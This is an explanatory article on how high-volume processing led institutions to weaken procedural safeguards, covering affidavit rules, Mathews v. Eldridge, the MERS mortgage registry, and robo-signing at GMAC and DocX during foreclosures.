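# How high-volume automation leads institutions to relax procedural safeguards: from foreclosure robo-signing to AI

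## What procedural safeguards do and how volume strains them

A procedural safeguard is a required step, such as a sworn statement, a hearing or a review, meant to catch errors before someone loses a right or property. Courts, government agencies and large companies rely on these safeguards, many of which took shape when people prepared each case by hand. Software can now produce claims, records and decisions much faster than people can check them. An institution that can't keep up may drop a check, keep it only as a formality, or leave the affected person to prove the result wrong.

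The two best documented cases come from American home lending around the 2008 financial crisis. One is MERS, a private electronic registry that the mortgage industry used instead of public land records. The other is robo-signing, in which mortgage company employees signed foreclosure documents in bulk without checking the facts in them. Later cases involve welfare debts, health insurance claims, and text and code generated by artificial intelligence (AI). The foreclosure cases involve a few ordinary legal devices, each of which guards against a different kind of mistake.

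### What each safeguard catches

An affidavit is a written statement that the signer swears is true and that a court may accept in place of live testimony. The oath makes lying risky because a person who swears falsely can be prosecuted for perjury. Under Rule 603 of the Federal Rules of Evidence, a witness's oath to testify truthfully must also take a form "designed to impress that duty on the witness's conscience".

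An honest signer can still be wrong by repeating what somebody else said. The personal-knowledge rule addresses this by requiring the witness to know the facts sworn to, either directly or through records the witness is qualified to vouch for. The Federal Rules of Civil Procedure's *Rule 56* applies the requirement to affidavits that ask a court to decide a case without trial. State courts have similar rules. The wording published by the Minnesota Legislature is nearly identical, and the Maine Judicial Branch's *Rule 56* (2011) also required the signer to supply sworn or certified copies of any papers the affidavit mentioned. According to LexisNexis' *Submitting Evidence in Support of a Motion for Summary Judgment*, mere belief is not enough, even if the signer swears to it. However, Rule 602 of the evidence rules allows a witness's own testimony to serve as proof of personal knowledge, so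 swearing to have it can go some way toward proving it, at least until somebody asks how the signer knows.

Bank employees rely on account records to learn that a borrower has missed a payment. When a party offers such a record to prove that its contents are true, the record is hearsay, an out-of-court statement that courts normally exclude. The business-records exception, Rule 803(6), admits it only under certain conditions. Someone with knowledge must have made the record, or passed on the information in it, at or near the time of the event. The business must have kept the record in the course of its regular activity, and must make records of that kind as a regular practice. A custodian or other qualified witness must establish all this by testimony or certificate. These conditions exclude records that a party put together late or for the occasion. According to vLex's *§ 33.10 Business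 Records*, courts trust the rest because most businesses cannot operate for long without accurate records; the federal drafters also cited systematic checking and habits of precision. The exception does not apply if the opponent shows that the record is untrustworthy, but the law leaves that task to the opponent, so nobody does it when the opponent never comes to court.

A notary generally certifies that the signer is the person named and signed at the stated time, but does not vouch for the facts in the document, according to the Congressional Research Service's *"Robo-Signing" and Other Alleged Documentation Problems in Judicial and Nonjudicial Foreclosure Processes* (2010). Notarization protects against forgery and impersonation, but a notarized affidavit can still be entirely false.

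Public recording, by contrast, mainly protects people outside the transaction. A lender that acquires a claim on a house files a notice with a county office and pays a fee, and anyone considering buying the house or lending against it can then look up the claim. In the Congressional Research Service report, Carpenter (2010) distinguishes three kinds of state recording law. In "pure race" states, the first party to record wins, even over an earlier claim it knew about. "Notice" states protect a later buyer who had no notice of the earlier claim, and "race-notice" states protect such a buyer only if they also record first. In all three, a lender that fails to record properly may lose priority to a later buyer, but the borrower still owes the debt.

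### From loan to foreclosure

A person who borrows to buy a house signs two documents. The note is the promise to repay, and it creates the debt. The mortgage, or in some states a deed of trust, gives the lender a claim on the house if the borrower does not pay.

The original lender often sells the loan. A document called an assignment transfers the mortgage from one holder to another, and a loan may go through several. According to the Congressional Research Service, more than half of all mortgages eventually reached either the government-sponsored mortgage companies Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac or an entity that existed only to own mortgages. In securitization, such an entity, typically a trust, holds a pool of loans and passes the borrowers' payments on to investors, who own securities backed by the pool.

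A servicer, not the investors, deals with the borrower. It collects mortgage payments and runs foreclosures for the loan's owner, and its main income is a fixed percentage of the loan principal. When a borrower falls behind, the servicer can try to negotiate new terms, which takes attention to one household's circumstances, or it can foreclose, which is more routine and usually lets it recover more in fees and expenses. So the party that swears to the debt is often neither the original lender nor the owner of the loan, and it has a financial reason to prefer foreclosure.

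In about half of the states, foreclosure usually goes through a court. The foreclosing party has to prove that a valid mortgage exists and that the borrower has defaulted. It can prove the mortgage with the original papers or, in most states, with an affidavit that the note is lost. It can usually prove the default and the amount owed by affidavit too. If the borrower raises no valid defense, the court sets a date for a sale, usually a public auction.

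The remaining states allow foreclosure without a court under a "power of sale" clause in the deed of trust. The same two facts must be true, but no judge asks for proof of them unless the homeowner sues, which in many states means seeking an injunction to stop the sale. The homeowner must show that irreparable harm is likely and that the claim will probably succeed, and may also have to post a bond.

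### Cases that nobody contests

Much of this machinery assumes an opponent who pushes back, and two common procedures let a court decide when the opponent does not.

Summary judgment is a decision without a trial, granted when there is "no genuine dispute as to any material fact" (Counsel Stack, *Federal Rules of Civil Procedure*). Under the rule published by the Maine Judicial Branch, the opposing party had to answer a properly supported motion with its own evidence. A borrower who denies the debt without attaching evidence can therefore lose to a single affidavit.

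A default judgment is a ruling against a defendant who never responded. In federal court, if the claim is for a fixed sum, a clerk can enter the judgment without a judge, based on an affidavit showing the amount due. Clerks now rarely do so. Vance (2025), in *Report of the Advisory Committee on Civil Rules*, recommended changing "must" to "may" in the rule requiring clerks to enter such judgments, so that a clerk who was unsure about the interest calculation, for example, could send the request to a judge. Defaults end fewer than 2% of federal civil cases. In state debt-collection cases, the rate is often over 70%, down from as high as 95% a decade earlier, according to research by the law professor Pamela Bookman that Vance cites.

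Many people who ignore a lawsuit do owe the money, and a trial would change nothing for them, so the default rate doesn't measure how often claims are wrong. But the procedure can't separate these people from those who owe less than the claim or owe it to someone else. Most foreclosures in court also go uncontested. Judges lack the capacity to go through a servicer's books, and an inaccurate affidavit rarely looks inaccurate, as the Congressional Research Service points out. In an uncontested case, the signer's review of the file may therefore be the only check on the claim.

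### *Mathews v. Eldridge* and the price of procedure

More checking costs money, and American constitutional law has an explicit test for how much checking the government must do. The Supreme Court set out that test in *Mathews v. Eldridge*, which the Social Security Administration republished as *SSR 76-23c* (1976).

Eldridge had received federal disability benefits since 1968. In 1972 a state agency sent him a questionnaire, collected reports from his physician and a psychiatric consultant, and told him by letter that it had tentatively decided his disability was over. He disagreed in writing. The agency stopped the payments anyway. He had a right to a hearing later in the appeals process, but argued that the Constitution required one before the money stopped, as the Court had held for welfare recipients in *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970). By six votes to two, the Court ruled against him after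 weighing three factors:

1. the private interest that the official action affects;
2. the risk that the existing procedure will wrongly take that interest away, and the probable value of additional safeguards;
3. the government's interest, including the fiscal and administrative burden of the extra procedure.

The private interest was income during the appeal, since a claimant who won received back pay. An appeal could take more than a year, and the families had little to fall back on. Their median liquid assets in 1965 were $940, according to a footnote in the text that FindLaw reproduces. The Court still ranked their need below that of welfare recipients, because eligibility for disability benefits does not depend on poverty. As for the risk of error, the decision rested mostly on medical reports, which doctors can put in writing, and claimants could respond to the evidence before the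 agency stopped their benefits. The reversal rates before the Court ranged from 3.3% to 58.6%, depending on which decisions one counted, and the justices treated them as relevant but far from decisive.

The remaining factor was the burden on the government. Justice Lewis Powell, writing for the majority, cited the cost of an "increased number of hearings" and of paying benefits to ineligible people while they awaited a decision. About 3.7 million people received payments under the program in fiscal 1974. Powell wrote that cost alone could not settle the question, but that at some point it may outweigh the benefit of another safeguard. He added that the money might come from deserving claimants.

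In simple arithmetic, volume should not affect the result of this test. Suppose that an extra check costs c per case and prevents an error with probability p, and that each error causes the affected person a loss of L. Over N cases, the check costs N × c and prevents losses of N × p × L. N appears on both sides and cancels out, so a check worth having for a hundred cases is also worth having for a million.

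In practice, the third factor still grows. All of N × c falls on one agency's budget, where officials can see it, while the losses from errors fall on scattered individuals. A court hearing a single claimant is then liable to compare one person's loss with the cost for the entire program. If the agency cannot add staff, c also rises, because each additional hearing delays the others.

Powell also wrote that the rules of due process depend on the risk of error in "the generality of cases, not the rare exceptions". In a large program, rare exceptions can still include many people, since 1% of 3.7 million is 37,000.

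Due process restrains government, so the *Mathews* test does not directly govern how a lender or an insurer checks its own files. But it can matter when a private party uses a court to take property. In *Mathews* the Court cited *Fuentes v. Shevin* (1972), a suit between private parties over the seizure of goods, where it had required more than a one-sided proceeding before a court clerk.

### Review time

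The strain on a checking step is easy to calculate. Review time is the working time available to a reviewer divided by the number of items to be approved. For a team:

review time per item = (number of reviewers × working time of each) ÷ number of items

In a hypothetical office, five people each review claims for six hours a day, or 1,800 minutes in total. If 100 claims arrive each day, they can spend an average of 18 minutes on each. If the office then installs software that prepares 1,000 claims a day and hires no more reviewers, that average falls to 1.8 minutes.

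Whether 108 seconds is enough depends on the check. It may be plenty for comparing two account numbers. But if a proper review takes 15 minutes, the five reviewers can manage only 120 claims a day, and the other 880 must either wait or be approved unread. If they wait, the queue will reach 17,600 after twenty working days. Because 108 seconds is an average, the office could spend nearly 18 minutes on each of 100 difficult claims and approve the rest with almost no review, which might be sensible if it can tell in advance which claims are difficult. The formula does limit the average time per claim, so a team that approves all 1,000 claims every day cannot have spent 15 minutes on each, even if its members sign statements that they did.

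An office in this position can hire more reviewers (fifty would restore the 18 minutes), slow the software down, or find a faster but equally effective way of checking. Each option takes money or time.

### Four ways a safeguard can weaken

An institution that does not pay that price may let the safeguard give way, and it can do so in four ways.

An institution may replace a safeguard with something else, as the mortgage industry did when it tracked loan transfers in MERS instead of in county records. A replacement is not necessarily worse. Welfare recipients got a hearing, while the disability program in *Mathews* relied on written evidence and access to the file, which the Court thought adequate for medical questions. The important questions are whether the new arrangement catches the errors that the old one caught and whether the same people can use it.

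When people perform a safeguard only in form, the failure is harder to spot. The signature, stamp and oath are all in place, but nobody has made the judgment they are supposed to record. This is usually called rubber-stamping, and robo-signing is an example. A court that receives a robo-signed affidavit sees the same words as on an honest one.

Repeal is the most open of the four. A legislature might, for instance, stop requiring notaries to witness affidavits. People can debate the change beforehand, and afterwards nobody relies on a check that no longer exists.

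The last possibility is reversal, in which the affected person has to disprove the institution's claim instead of the institution having to prove it. The burden of proof is the duty to produce the evidence that decides a disputed fact, and the law sometimes shifts part of it deliberately. Under Rule 301 of the Federal Rules of Evidence, a presumption in a civil case requires the party it works against to produce evidence, but the burden of persuading the court stays where it was. Power-of-sale foreclosure has a similar practical effect, because the sale goes ahead unless the homeowner sues. State legislatures chose that design, so it is not in itself a sign that volume has overwhelmed anyone.

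The four can also occur together. If a servicer's employee signs an affidavit without reading the file, and the borrower does not know how to answer it, the safeguard survives only in form. The burden of proof has in effect moved to the borrower, although no legislature or court decided that it should.

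## MERS: a private registry in place of public land records

When a lender kept a loan until the borrower paid it off, recording the mortgage meant one filing and one fee. Securitization multiplied the filings because a loan usually changes hands several times on its way into a trust. *The Paper Chase* (Levitin, 2013) describes the standard chain, in which the original lender sells the loan to a sponsor, the sponsor sells it to a "depositor" (a shell company created for the deal), and the depositor transfers it to the trust. Using the depositor helps protect the loans from the original lender's creditors if that lender goes bankrupt, and the deal's credit rating and accounting treatment also depend on this step. The parties therefore need proof that every transfer took place in the right order.

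In the county records, that proof is a chain of assignments. Recording a mortgage typically cost about $35, according to *Written Testimony of Christopher L. Peterson* (2010), by a law professor and MERS critic. If recording an assignment cost the same, three assignments would add about $105 to the cost of a loan. Lenders did not have to record each assignment, but leaving one unrecorded put the loan buyer's priority at risk.

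R.K. Arnold, chief executive of MERS's parent company, told a House subcommittee that surges of assignments had also overwhelmed county recorders at times, and that some took more than a year to record one (Arnold, 2010, *Remarks of R.K. Arnold*). Many assignments were missing, incomplete or misfiled. An assignment that named the wrong property left the lender with no recorded claim on the right house and placed a false claim on a stranger's house.

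The stock market had already solved a similar problem. In the 1960s a seller of shares had to deliver a paper certificate, and brokers could not keep up as trading grew. Levitin notes that $4.12 billion of trades missed their delivery dates in December 1968 alone. The solution centered on the Depository Trust Company, which keeps the certificates in its vaults and registers them in the name of a single nominee, a party named in a public record on behalf of the real owner. The company tracks the investors on its own books.

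In 1993 an industry white paper proposed a similar system for mortgages. A single company would be listed in county records as the mortgage holder and would stay listed no matter how often the loan was transferred. That company became Mortgage Electronic Registration Systems, or MERS, whose registry began in 1997.

Unlike the stock depository, MERS stores none of the documents whose ownership it tracks. It also lacks a statutory basis and rests instead on private contracts and the general law of agency, whereas commercial law sets out the depository's duties to investors and the Securities and Exchange Commission must approve the depository's rules. The industry took legal advice first. Arnold cited a 1996–97 review of all fifty states by the law firm Covington & Burling, but Levitin criticized the firm's 1997 opinion letter for lacking a fifty-state analysis, even though property law varies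 from state to state.

### One loan's path through the system

A lender that plans to sell a loan gives it an 18-digit Mortgage Identification Number, which stays with the loan until the borrower pays it off. At closing, the borrower signs the note and a mortgage. The mortgage's standard wording names MERS as the "mortgagee", the party that holds the claim on the house, but adds that it is "acting solely as nominee for Lender and Lender's successors and assigns". The lender records the mortgage with the county, whose index lists MERS, and then registers the loan in the MERS database.

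The note goes to a custodian, usually a bank. To sell the loan, the lender endorses the note, like a check, and delivers it to the buyer. Both parties then confirm the sale in the database, which MERS calls an "electronic handshake". If the buyer does not confirm, the software flags the sale for follow-up. Servicers can also sell the right to collect the payments, and they log those sales the same way.

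Nobody files anything with the county after these sales, since MERS is still the mortgagee. In Arnold's view, members no longer needed assignments at all when they dealt with one another. He rejected the idea that MERS had simply moved assignments from paper to computer. Courts and tax offices had also relied on the county entry to know where to send legal notices about the house. MERS took over that function, receiving millions of notices and forwarding them to the servicers.

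If the borrower defaults, the owner of the loan can foreclose in two ways. It can have someone authorized to sign for MERS assign the mortgage to the company that will foreclose, which then records the assignment with the county. This puts a paper assignment in the county's records, but only when a company needs it to foreclose, perhaps years after the loan was transferred. Or the owner can give the original note to someone authorized to sign for MERS and foreclose in MERS's name.

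Foreclosing in MERS's name saved the cost of an assignment, but MERS's rules required the original note to be available. According to Arnold, this requirement was a major reason most foreclosures did not go ahead in MERS's name. The rule was a check on who could foreclose, but members could avoid it by first assigning the mortgage out of the system.

### Fees, members and owners

MERS charged its members fees but earned nothing from foreclosures. In 2010 a member paid between $264 and $7,500 a year, depending on its size. It also paid a one-time fee of $6.95 to register a loan with MERS as mortgagee, and between $1.00 and $7.95 when it sold the servicing rights to another member. A lender could also register a loan for 97 cents without naming MERS in the county records.

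By then about 3,000 lenders belonged to MERS. They had registered some 66 million loans since 1997, and about 31 million of these were still active, roughly half of the country's active mortgages. Peterson and Levitin both give 60%, a press estimate from 2007. About 50 people worked at the head office in Virginia, and Hewlett-Packard ran the database with another 150.

The principal owners of MERS were Fannie Mae, Freddie Mac, Bank of America, Chase, Wells Fargo, HSBC, CitiMortgage, GMAC and two trade associations, the Mortgage Bankers Association and the American Land Title Association. The companies that saved money on recording therefore controlled the registry that replaced it.

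Counties lost the fees, which in some places helped fund courts, schools and police. Arnold answered that nobody owes a fee for a document that no longer needs to exist, that the recorders had less work, and that borrowers had ultimately paid for the assignments. A Pennsylvania county recorder persuaded a federal trial court in 2012 that state law required the recording of every mortgage assignment, but an appeals court reversed that ruling in 2015.

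Levitin is more concerned about how costs shifted within the industry. The firms that packaged and sold the loans saved money at the start, but the investors who bought the securities bore the cost later, when servicers tried to foreclose and could not easily prove who held each loan.

### Twenty thousand officers

With 50 employees, MERS could not sign the paperwork for 31 million loans, so its members' own staff signed it. Each member chose some of its employees, and MERS appointed them as its vice presidents or assistant secretaries, also known as certifying officers, but did not pay them. They could assign mortgages, release them after repayment, start foreclosures and file documents in bankruptcy cases, all in MERS's name. Peterson put their number at about 20,000 in 2010, and Levitin, relying on Delaware's complaint against MERS's parent company, puts it at over 20,000.

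The appointments took little effort. A member typed people's names into a web page, which generated a corporate resolution appointing them, and MERS sold its corporate seal online for $25, according to Peterson. Delaware, where MERS is incorporated, lets a company have officers who are not its employees. Arnold added that the same people would have handled the same foreclosures without MERS, because loan owners generally let servicers sign for them.

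This point about who did the work is fair, and it means the older practice was not a good example of independent review. But when one company assigns a mortgage to another and each signs for itself, the company giving up the mortgage has some reason to check that it owns the mortgage and that the right buyer is getting it. With MERS, a servicer's employee could sign as a MERS vice president and transfer the mortgage to the servicer, so no one outside the servicer had to agree that the transfer was correct.

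A federal judge in Massachusetts criticized this arrangement in *Culhane v. Aurora Loan Services* (2011). In a passage that Levitin quotes, the judge objected to officers "wearing 'two hats'" and compared their rank to that of "an Admiral in the Georgia navy". The judge still ruled for the servicer.

In 2009, MERS learned that some certifying officers did not have authority to sign for the companies that employed them. As vice presidents of MERS, they could still transfer the legal claim on a person's house.

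### How accurate was the database?

Mortgage buyers had a strong reason to record their purchases with the county, because they risked losing priority if they didn't. They faced no equivalent penalty for failing to enter a transfer in the MERS database. In a 2009 deposition quoted by Peterson, a lawyer asked Arnold whether he expected members to enter every transfer. "It's not so much that we expect it," Arnold answered, explaining that MERS offered the capability.

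A year later Arnold told Congress that members had to report the servicer of each loan and that MERS audited their entries. Levitin agrees that reporting the servicer was required but says that MERS did not enforce the rule and that reporting the owner was voluntary. The judge in *Culhane* called MERS "the Wikipedia of land registration systems". MERS kept no copies of the documents behind a transfer, so an outsider could not go to MERS to check an entry against them.

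Two attempts to measure the errors suggested that they were common. Delaware alleged in its complaint that 21 of a sample of 100 loans had inaccurate entries. That figure comes from a litigant, and even if the sample was random, it was so small that the true rate could easily be eight percentage points higher or lower. In *Foreclosure in California* (2012), the consulting firm Aequitas Compliance Solutions compared MERS entries with the party that the foreclosure papers named as holding the deed of trust, and found that they matched only 42% of the time.

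A mismatch shows that at least one record is wrong or out of date, but not which one. Some mismatches might also come from naming, since MERS usually listed the trustee bank and not the particular trust. Neither figure measures how often county records contained comparable errors, so they cannot settle whether MERS was worse than the records it replaced. They do show that a court could not safely treat a MERS entry as proof of ownership.

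The county records had flaws of their own. Peterson concedes that searching them was slow, expensive and "often not especially reliable", and Arnold points out that they never tracked sales of the note. *Losing the Paper* (White, 2012), a survey of mortgage transfers just before the 2008 crisis, found a widening gap between law and practice and concluded that the legal structures for both paper and electronic transfers were failing. White proposes, among other remedies, combining the note and mortgage in a single document and registering one authoritative electronic version, along with every change of owner.

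The database had one clear advantage for borrowers. Anyone with the loan number could call a free telephone line or use a website to find the current servicer, even if the previous one had gone out of business. After Congress required lenders to tell borrowers about changes of ownership, MERS added a service that also identified the owner. Arnold reported that 97% of members had agreed to take part. Fannie Mae had agreed, but Freddie Mac had not.

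The service was less useful for loans in a trust. It gave the name of the trustee bank, but a large trustee bank might act for thousands of trusts, each with its own contract. A borrower needed that contract to find out whether the servicer had authority to reduce the payments. When Peterson tried a search in September 2010, the website showed a message that the investor "has chosen not to display their information", so it was unclear whether MERS knew who the investor was.

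### Owner or agent?

The standard mortgage called MERS both the mortgagee and a nominee. Peterson argued it could not be both, because a company cannot own a right and also be merely someone else's agent for that right. He thought either description alone would cause trouble.

If MERS was only an agent, it was unclear whether state law let it appear in the land records in place of the owner. Nearly all recording statutes predated MERS. Levitin contrasts them with the rules on loans secured by movable property, which expressly let a lender file in the name of a representative. If MERS was the true mortgagee, it held the mortgage while another company held the note. The Supreme Court said in *Carpenter v. Longan* (1872) that the two are inseparable, and that an assignment of the mortgage alone is "a nullity".

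Peterson also accused MERS of calling itself a mortgagee or a nominee depending on which suited it. In 2004 its lawyer wrote that MERS could assign mortgages because it was the mortgagee and held legal title. In a 2008 case under the federal debt-collection statute, its side argued that MERS could not be liable because it had "acted solely as the nominee".

MERS answered that a nominee, by definition, holds "bare legal title for the benefit of others", so it could hold the title and still be an agent. According to Arnold, the mortgage legally follows the note, so whoever buys the note gets the benefit of the mortgage, and MERS keeps holding the title for the new owner. The borrower had agreed to this by signing the mortgage, and the members by joining MERS.

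This answer depends on the loan's owner having agreed to let MERS act as its agent, but Levitin observes that the depositors in securitization deals almost never belonged to MERS. If so, MERS may have stopped representing the loan's owner when the depositor acquired the loan, and it isn't clear whether it started again when the loan reached the trust. He expects that the mortgage would still bind the borrower in most states. The harm would fall on the trust, whose claim might rank behind that of a lender with a second mortgage on the same house.

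### How the courts divided

The Kansas Supreme Court took up the question in *Landmark National Bank v. Kesler* (2009). Boyd Kesler had two mortgages on his house. Landmark held the first, and Millennia Mortgage had made the second, with MERS as its nominee. When Landmark sued to foreclose, it named Kesler and Millennia as defendants but not MERS. Neither defendant responded, so Landmark won by default and the house went to auction. Sovereign Bank then said it had acquired the second mortgage. Sovereign and MERS asked the court to undo the judgment because nobody had notified them of the case.

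The trial court refused, and the Supreme Court unanimously upheld the refusal. The justices wrote that the parties had defined "nominee" much as the blind men in the Indian legend described an elephant, each according to the part he was touching. They based their decision on MERS's stake in the loan rather than on the term. MERS had not lent Kesler any money and he owed it none, so it had not shown that Landmark needed to include it in the suit. The justices also objected, in a passage that Peterson quotes, that MERS left the public unable to find out who was owed the debt.

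The court did not declare every MERS mortgage void. Sovereign suffered because its name was not in the county records and its nominee had no right to notice of the case. Under the older practice, Sovereign could have protected itself by recording an assignment. The Arkansas Supreme Court decided a similar case the same year and also held that MERS was not entitled to notice of a foreclosure.

A federal court in Missouri reached the opposite result in 2010, holding in *MERS v. Bellistri* that failing to notify MERS had violated the company's constitutional right to due process. A Missouri bankruptcy judge ruled that year, in *In re Tucker*, that the deed of trust clearly authorized MERS to act for the lender. In Arizona, a federal court hearing a group of related cases stated that "The MERS System is not fraudulent". Minnesota's legislature had dealt with part of the question in 2004 by expressly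 allowing nominees to record assignments.

Some of the disagreement comes from differences in state law and in what the courts had to decide. When a borrower challenged MERS's power to foreclose, a judge could point to the document in which the borrower had granted that power. This reasoning is less convincing when the dispute involves a third party, such as Landmark, that never signed the document and had only the public record to rely on. Maine's highest court was unusual in ruling against MERS on the mortgage itself. It held that MERS was not a mortgagee because it had no enforceable right to the debt, reasoning that led to the court's costly *Greenleaf* decision in 2014.

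### Cheaper transfers and more lending

MERS made loans easier to sell, which may have encouraged lenders to make more of them. Lewellen and Williams (2021) tested this in *Did technology contribute to the housing boom?*, using records from the Massachusetts Registry of Deeds. They found that MERS increased mortgage lending, mainly by nonbank lenders and mainly to people with low incomes. These mortgages also had higher foreclosure rates.

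The study's method relied on the fact that a sale can stay inside MERS only if both the seller and the buyer are members. When a company that buys mortgages joins, lenders that are already members can sell to it more cheaply, but other lenders gain nothing. According to the economist Vickery (2019), in *Discussion of: Did Technology Contribute to the Housing Boom?*, a draft of the study compared lenders that already belonged to MERS with lenders that stayed outside it throughout. Both groups had sold loans to the same buyer in the year before it joined. Lending by the members rose by 11% in the year after the buyer joined.

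Vickery was not sure that MERS had caused the rise. Any lender could join for about $250, and he found it odd that so many would pass up such a large gain. Buyers may have joined MERS because they already wanted more of the loans that nonbank lenders specialized in, in which case lending would have grown anyway. He also objected that the draft left lenders that joined later out of the comparison group, which may have filled it with companies that were slow to adapt in general.

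Extra lending to poorer households would probably raise the foreclosure rate on its own, so the higher rate is not evidence that bad records caused anyone to default. But if MERS did increase lending, it also added to the large volume of loan sales it was built to handle.

### Later rules and new owners

MERS tightened its rules several times. In 2005 it noticed that companies foreclosing in Florida were relying heavily on affidavits that the note was lost, and it banned them in Florida foreclosures brought in its own name. In 2006 it extended the ban nationwide and stopped all foreclosures in its name in Florida. After the 2009 discovery about signing authority, it accepted only officers of the member company as signers and introduced an online examination and annual renewal.

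In 2010 MERS found that some of its certifying officers were robo-signers. It suspended them until they had retrained and passed the examination again, and required their employers to explain how they would prevent a repeat. Arnold presented this as proof that MERS enforced its standards. But MERS acted late, after more than a decade of appointing officers. Testing officers' knowledge also does not give them time to read each file.

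In 2011 MERS barred members from foreclosing in its name nationwide, so a member must now assign the mortgage out of MERS before starting a foreclosure. Intercontinental Exchange, which owns the New York Stock Exchange, took a majority stake in MERS's parent company in 2016 and bought the rest in 2018. Lenders still name MERS as nominee in new mortgages.

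## Robo-signing: how foreclosure affidavits were mass-produced

An assignment signed in MERS's name could fill a gap in the record of who held a mortgage. To foreclose in court, the servicer also needed someone, usually one of its own employees, to swear to the debt. GMAC Mortgage, the country's fifth-largest servicer, gave this work to a 15-person "document execution team" in Fort Washington, Pennsylvania. Jeffrey Stephan led the team and was its only signing officer.

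On June 7, 2010, Thomas Cox, a retired bank lawyer who was defending a Maine homeowner for free, questioned Stephan under oath for about an hour and a half. In the Maine District Court's *Oral deposition of Jeffrey D. Stephan* (2010), Stephan explained step by step how GMAC produced its affidavits. Cox (2010), in *Foreclosed Justice*, later gave Congress the transcript and the affidavit that had prompted the deposition.

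The homeowner, Nicolle Bradbury, had borrowed $75,000 in 2003 against a house in Denmark, Maine. Fannie Mae owned the loan and GMAC serviced it. In August 2009, Stephan swore that she had missed every payment since October 2008. In January 2010, a judge relied on that affidavit to rule her liable, which left only the amount to be settled.

### The signing line at GMAC

An affidavit went through six steps:

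1. An outside law firm drafted it, including the amounts owed, and uploaded it to LPS, a computer system that GMAC and its lawyers used to communicate. The firm left the signer's name blank.
2. One member of Stephan's team printed the draft. Others filled in the blanks and stamped it with his name and title, "Limited Signing Officer".
3. They brought it to his cubicle in a folder with other documents. Sometimes the legal complaint came with it, and sometimes he got the affidavit alone.
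4. Stephan compared the amounts with GMAC's loan database, Fiserv, and signed.
5. His staff took the signed affidavit to one of about six notaries in the department. Stephan did not go with them.
6. The staff sent it back to the law firm by Federal Express.

Stephan had worked in collections and foreclosures since 1992. Another team leader trained him for the signing job in three days, without written materials, and mostly reviewed what he already knew about the database. Nobody had taught him about summary judgment, although he knew that judges relied on his affidavits. GMAC did not pay him by the document, and he believed he was following its procedures.

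He told Cox that he looked at the principal, interest, late charges and escrow (money held for taxes and insurance) "in general terms", not to the penny. He also looked at the due date and the borrower's name, and made sure he had authority to sign for the company concerned. He did not read the other paragraphs or inspect the exhibits, and nobody in the department checked that they were attached.

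His staff did not verify anything either. Stephan said he relied on the law firms to make sure the documents were accurate, while the firms needed his signature because they could not testify to the debt themselves. His check of the database could catch a typing error in a lawyer's draft, but if GMAC had recorded a payment wrongly, it could confirm the wrong balance. Stephan did not know how payments got into the database or what GMAC did to keep it accurate.

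### Seventy-two seconds per document

Stephan estimated that the law firms sent about 400 new requests a day and that he signed 6,000 to 8,000 documents a month. He said the monthly figure might have been 10,000 in December 2009, and he assumed it was even higher in August 2009, when he signed the Bradbury affidavit.

At 400 documents a day, an eight-hour day leaves 72 seconds for each, with no time for lunch or for supervising 14 people. At 10,000 documents a month, with 21 working days, the average drops to about a minute.

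When Cox asked how long a summary judgment affidavit took, Stephan answered, "Anywhere from five to 10 minutes, off the top of my head." That could be true even though 400 documents at five minutes each would take more than 33 hours, because the 400 included mortgage assignments, deeds and other papers that needed less checking. If 50 of them were summary judgment affidavits and he spent five minutes on each, he would have had about 39 seconds for each of the other 350. He never said how many were affidavits, so the 72-second average across all his paperwork doesn't show how long he spent on Bradbury's case.

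Stephan's routine did not include reading the affidavits, so he would not have known most of their contents even if he had spent ten minutes on each one.

A longer check would not have been very expensive either. If GMAC had spent five to ten minutes on every document, including those that needed less, it would have needed five to nine people doing Stephan's job. Cox argues that GMAC found it cheaper to pay one person a low wage to sign than to hire and train enough employees who knew the facts.

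### What Stephan swore to

The affidavit had ten numbered paragraphs, followed by a notary's certificate. Much of it conflicts with Stephan's testimony.

| Statement in the affidavit or certificate | Stephan's testimony |
|---|---|
| He had custody and control of the loan records. | He could view electronic records but had no control over the system and no paper files. |
| He had personal knowledge of those records. | He looked at the amounts, the due date and the borrower's name. |
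| The attached note, mortgage, assignment and default notice were true copies. | He did not inspect exhibits. |
| GMAC sent Bradbury a default notice around November 7, 2008. | He did not know whether anything except the due date and balances was true. |
| He appeared before the notary and swore an oath. | He did not appear before the notary. |

To vouch for GMAC's records, Stephan had to know how the company made and kept them. The affidavit repeated the conditions of the business-records exception nearly word for word and applied them to every earlier holder and servicer of the loan as well. But Stephan could not explain how GMAC or any of the others recorded payments.

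In another Maine case, GMAC argued that his lack of personal knowledge was immaterial because he had relied on business records. This is a fair answer to the complaint that he had not witnessed the events, but it does not address his failure to open most of the records.

In Bradbury's case, reading the exhibits might have revealed a mistake. Stephan had sworn that true copies of her note and mortgage were attached, but the exhibits left out a later agreement that changed the terms of both. Justice Jon Levy pointed out the omission in a dissent in the Supreme Judicial Court of Maine's *Federal National Mortgage Ass'n v. Bradbury* (2011). Stephan had testified that the database showed such modifications, but he did not know whether his affidavits ever mentioned them.

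### Signers at other banks

Employees of other servicers described similar routines. The news organization ProPublica collected several of their depositions in 2010.

Beth Ann Cottrell of Chase testified in a Florida case that she lacked her "own personal knowledge" of what she signed, but had "personal knowledge that my staff has personal knowledge". A manager can properly testify about how her department keeps its records. But Cottrell also signed statements that a company had the right to foreclose, and she admitted she did not know whether they were true. If her staff did know, they could have signed the affidavits themselves, and a borrower's lawyer could then have questioned them.

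Erica Johnson-Seck of OneWest Bank spent "not more than 30 seconds" on each document and relied on an outside contractor, Lender Processing Services, to check the information. Herman John Kennerty of Wells Fargo signed fewer documents than some of the others but testified that he checked only the dates.

All of these signers except Kennerty said someone else was supposed to have done the checking. Cottrell named her staff, Johnson-Seck a contractor and Stephan the law firms. Large companies normally divide work this way, and it can be reliable if someone eventually does the checking. Nothing in Stephan's testimony indicates that anyone did so in GMAC's case.

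### DocX and the forged signatures

Lender Processing Services also owned DocX, a Georgia company that prepared mortgage documents for servicers and filed them with county recorders. The servicers authorized particular DocX employees to sign for them. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Former Executive at Florida-Based Lender Processing Services Inc. Admits Role*, DocX's chief executive, Lorraine Brown, had other employees sign in the authorized employees' names. Notaries then certified the signatures as genuine.

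DocX also hired temporary workers, some of whom signed thousands of documents a day. Signing even 2,000 in an eight-hour day would leave about 14 seconds for each. The scheme lasted six years and produced more than a million documents with forged signatures and false notarizations. Many were mortgage assignments or affidavits about lost notes, which servicers later used in foreclosure and bankruptcy cases. Brown admitted that the purpose was to handle more documents and make more money. DocX took in about $60 million between 2003 and 2009.

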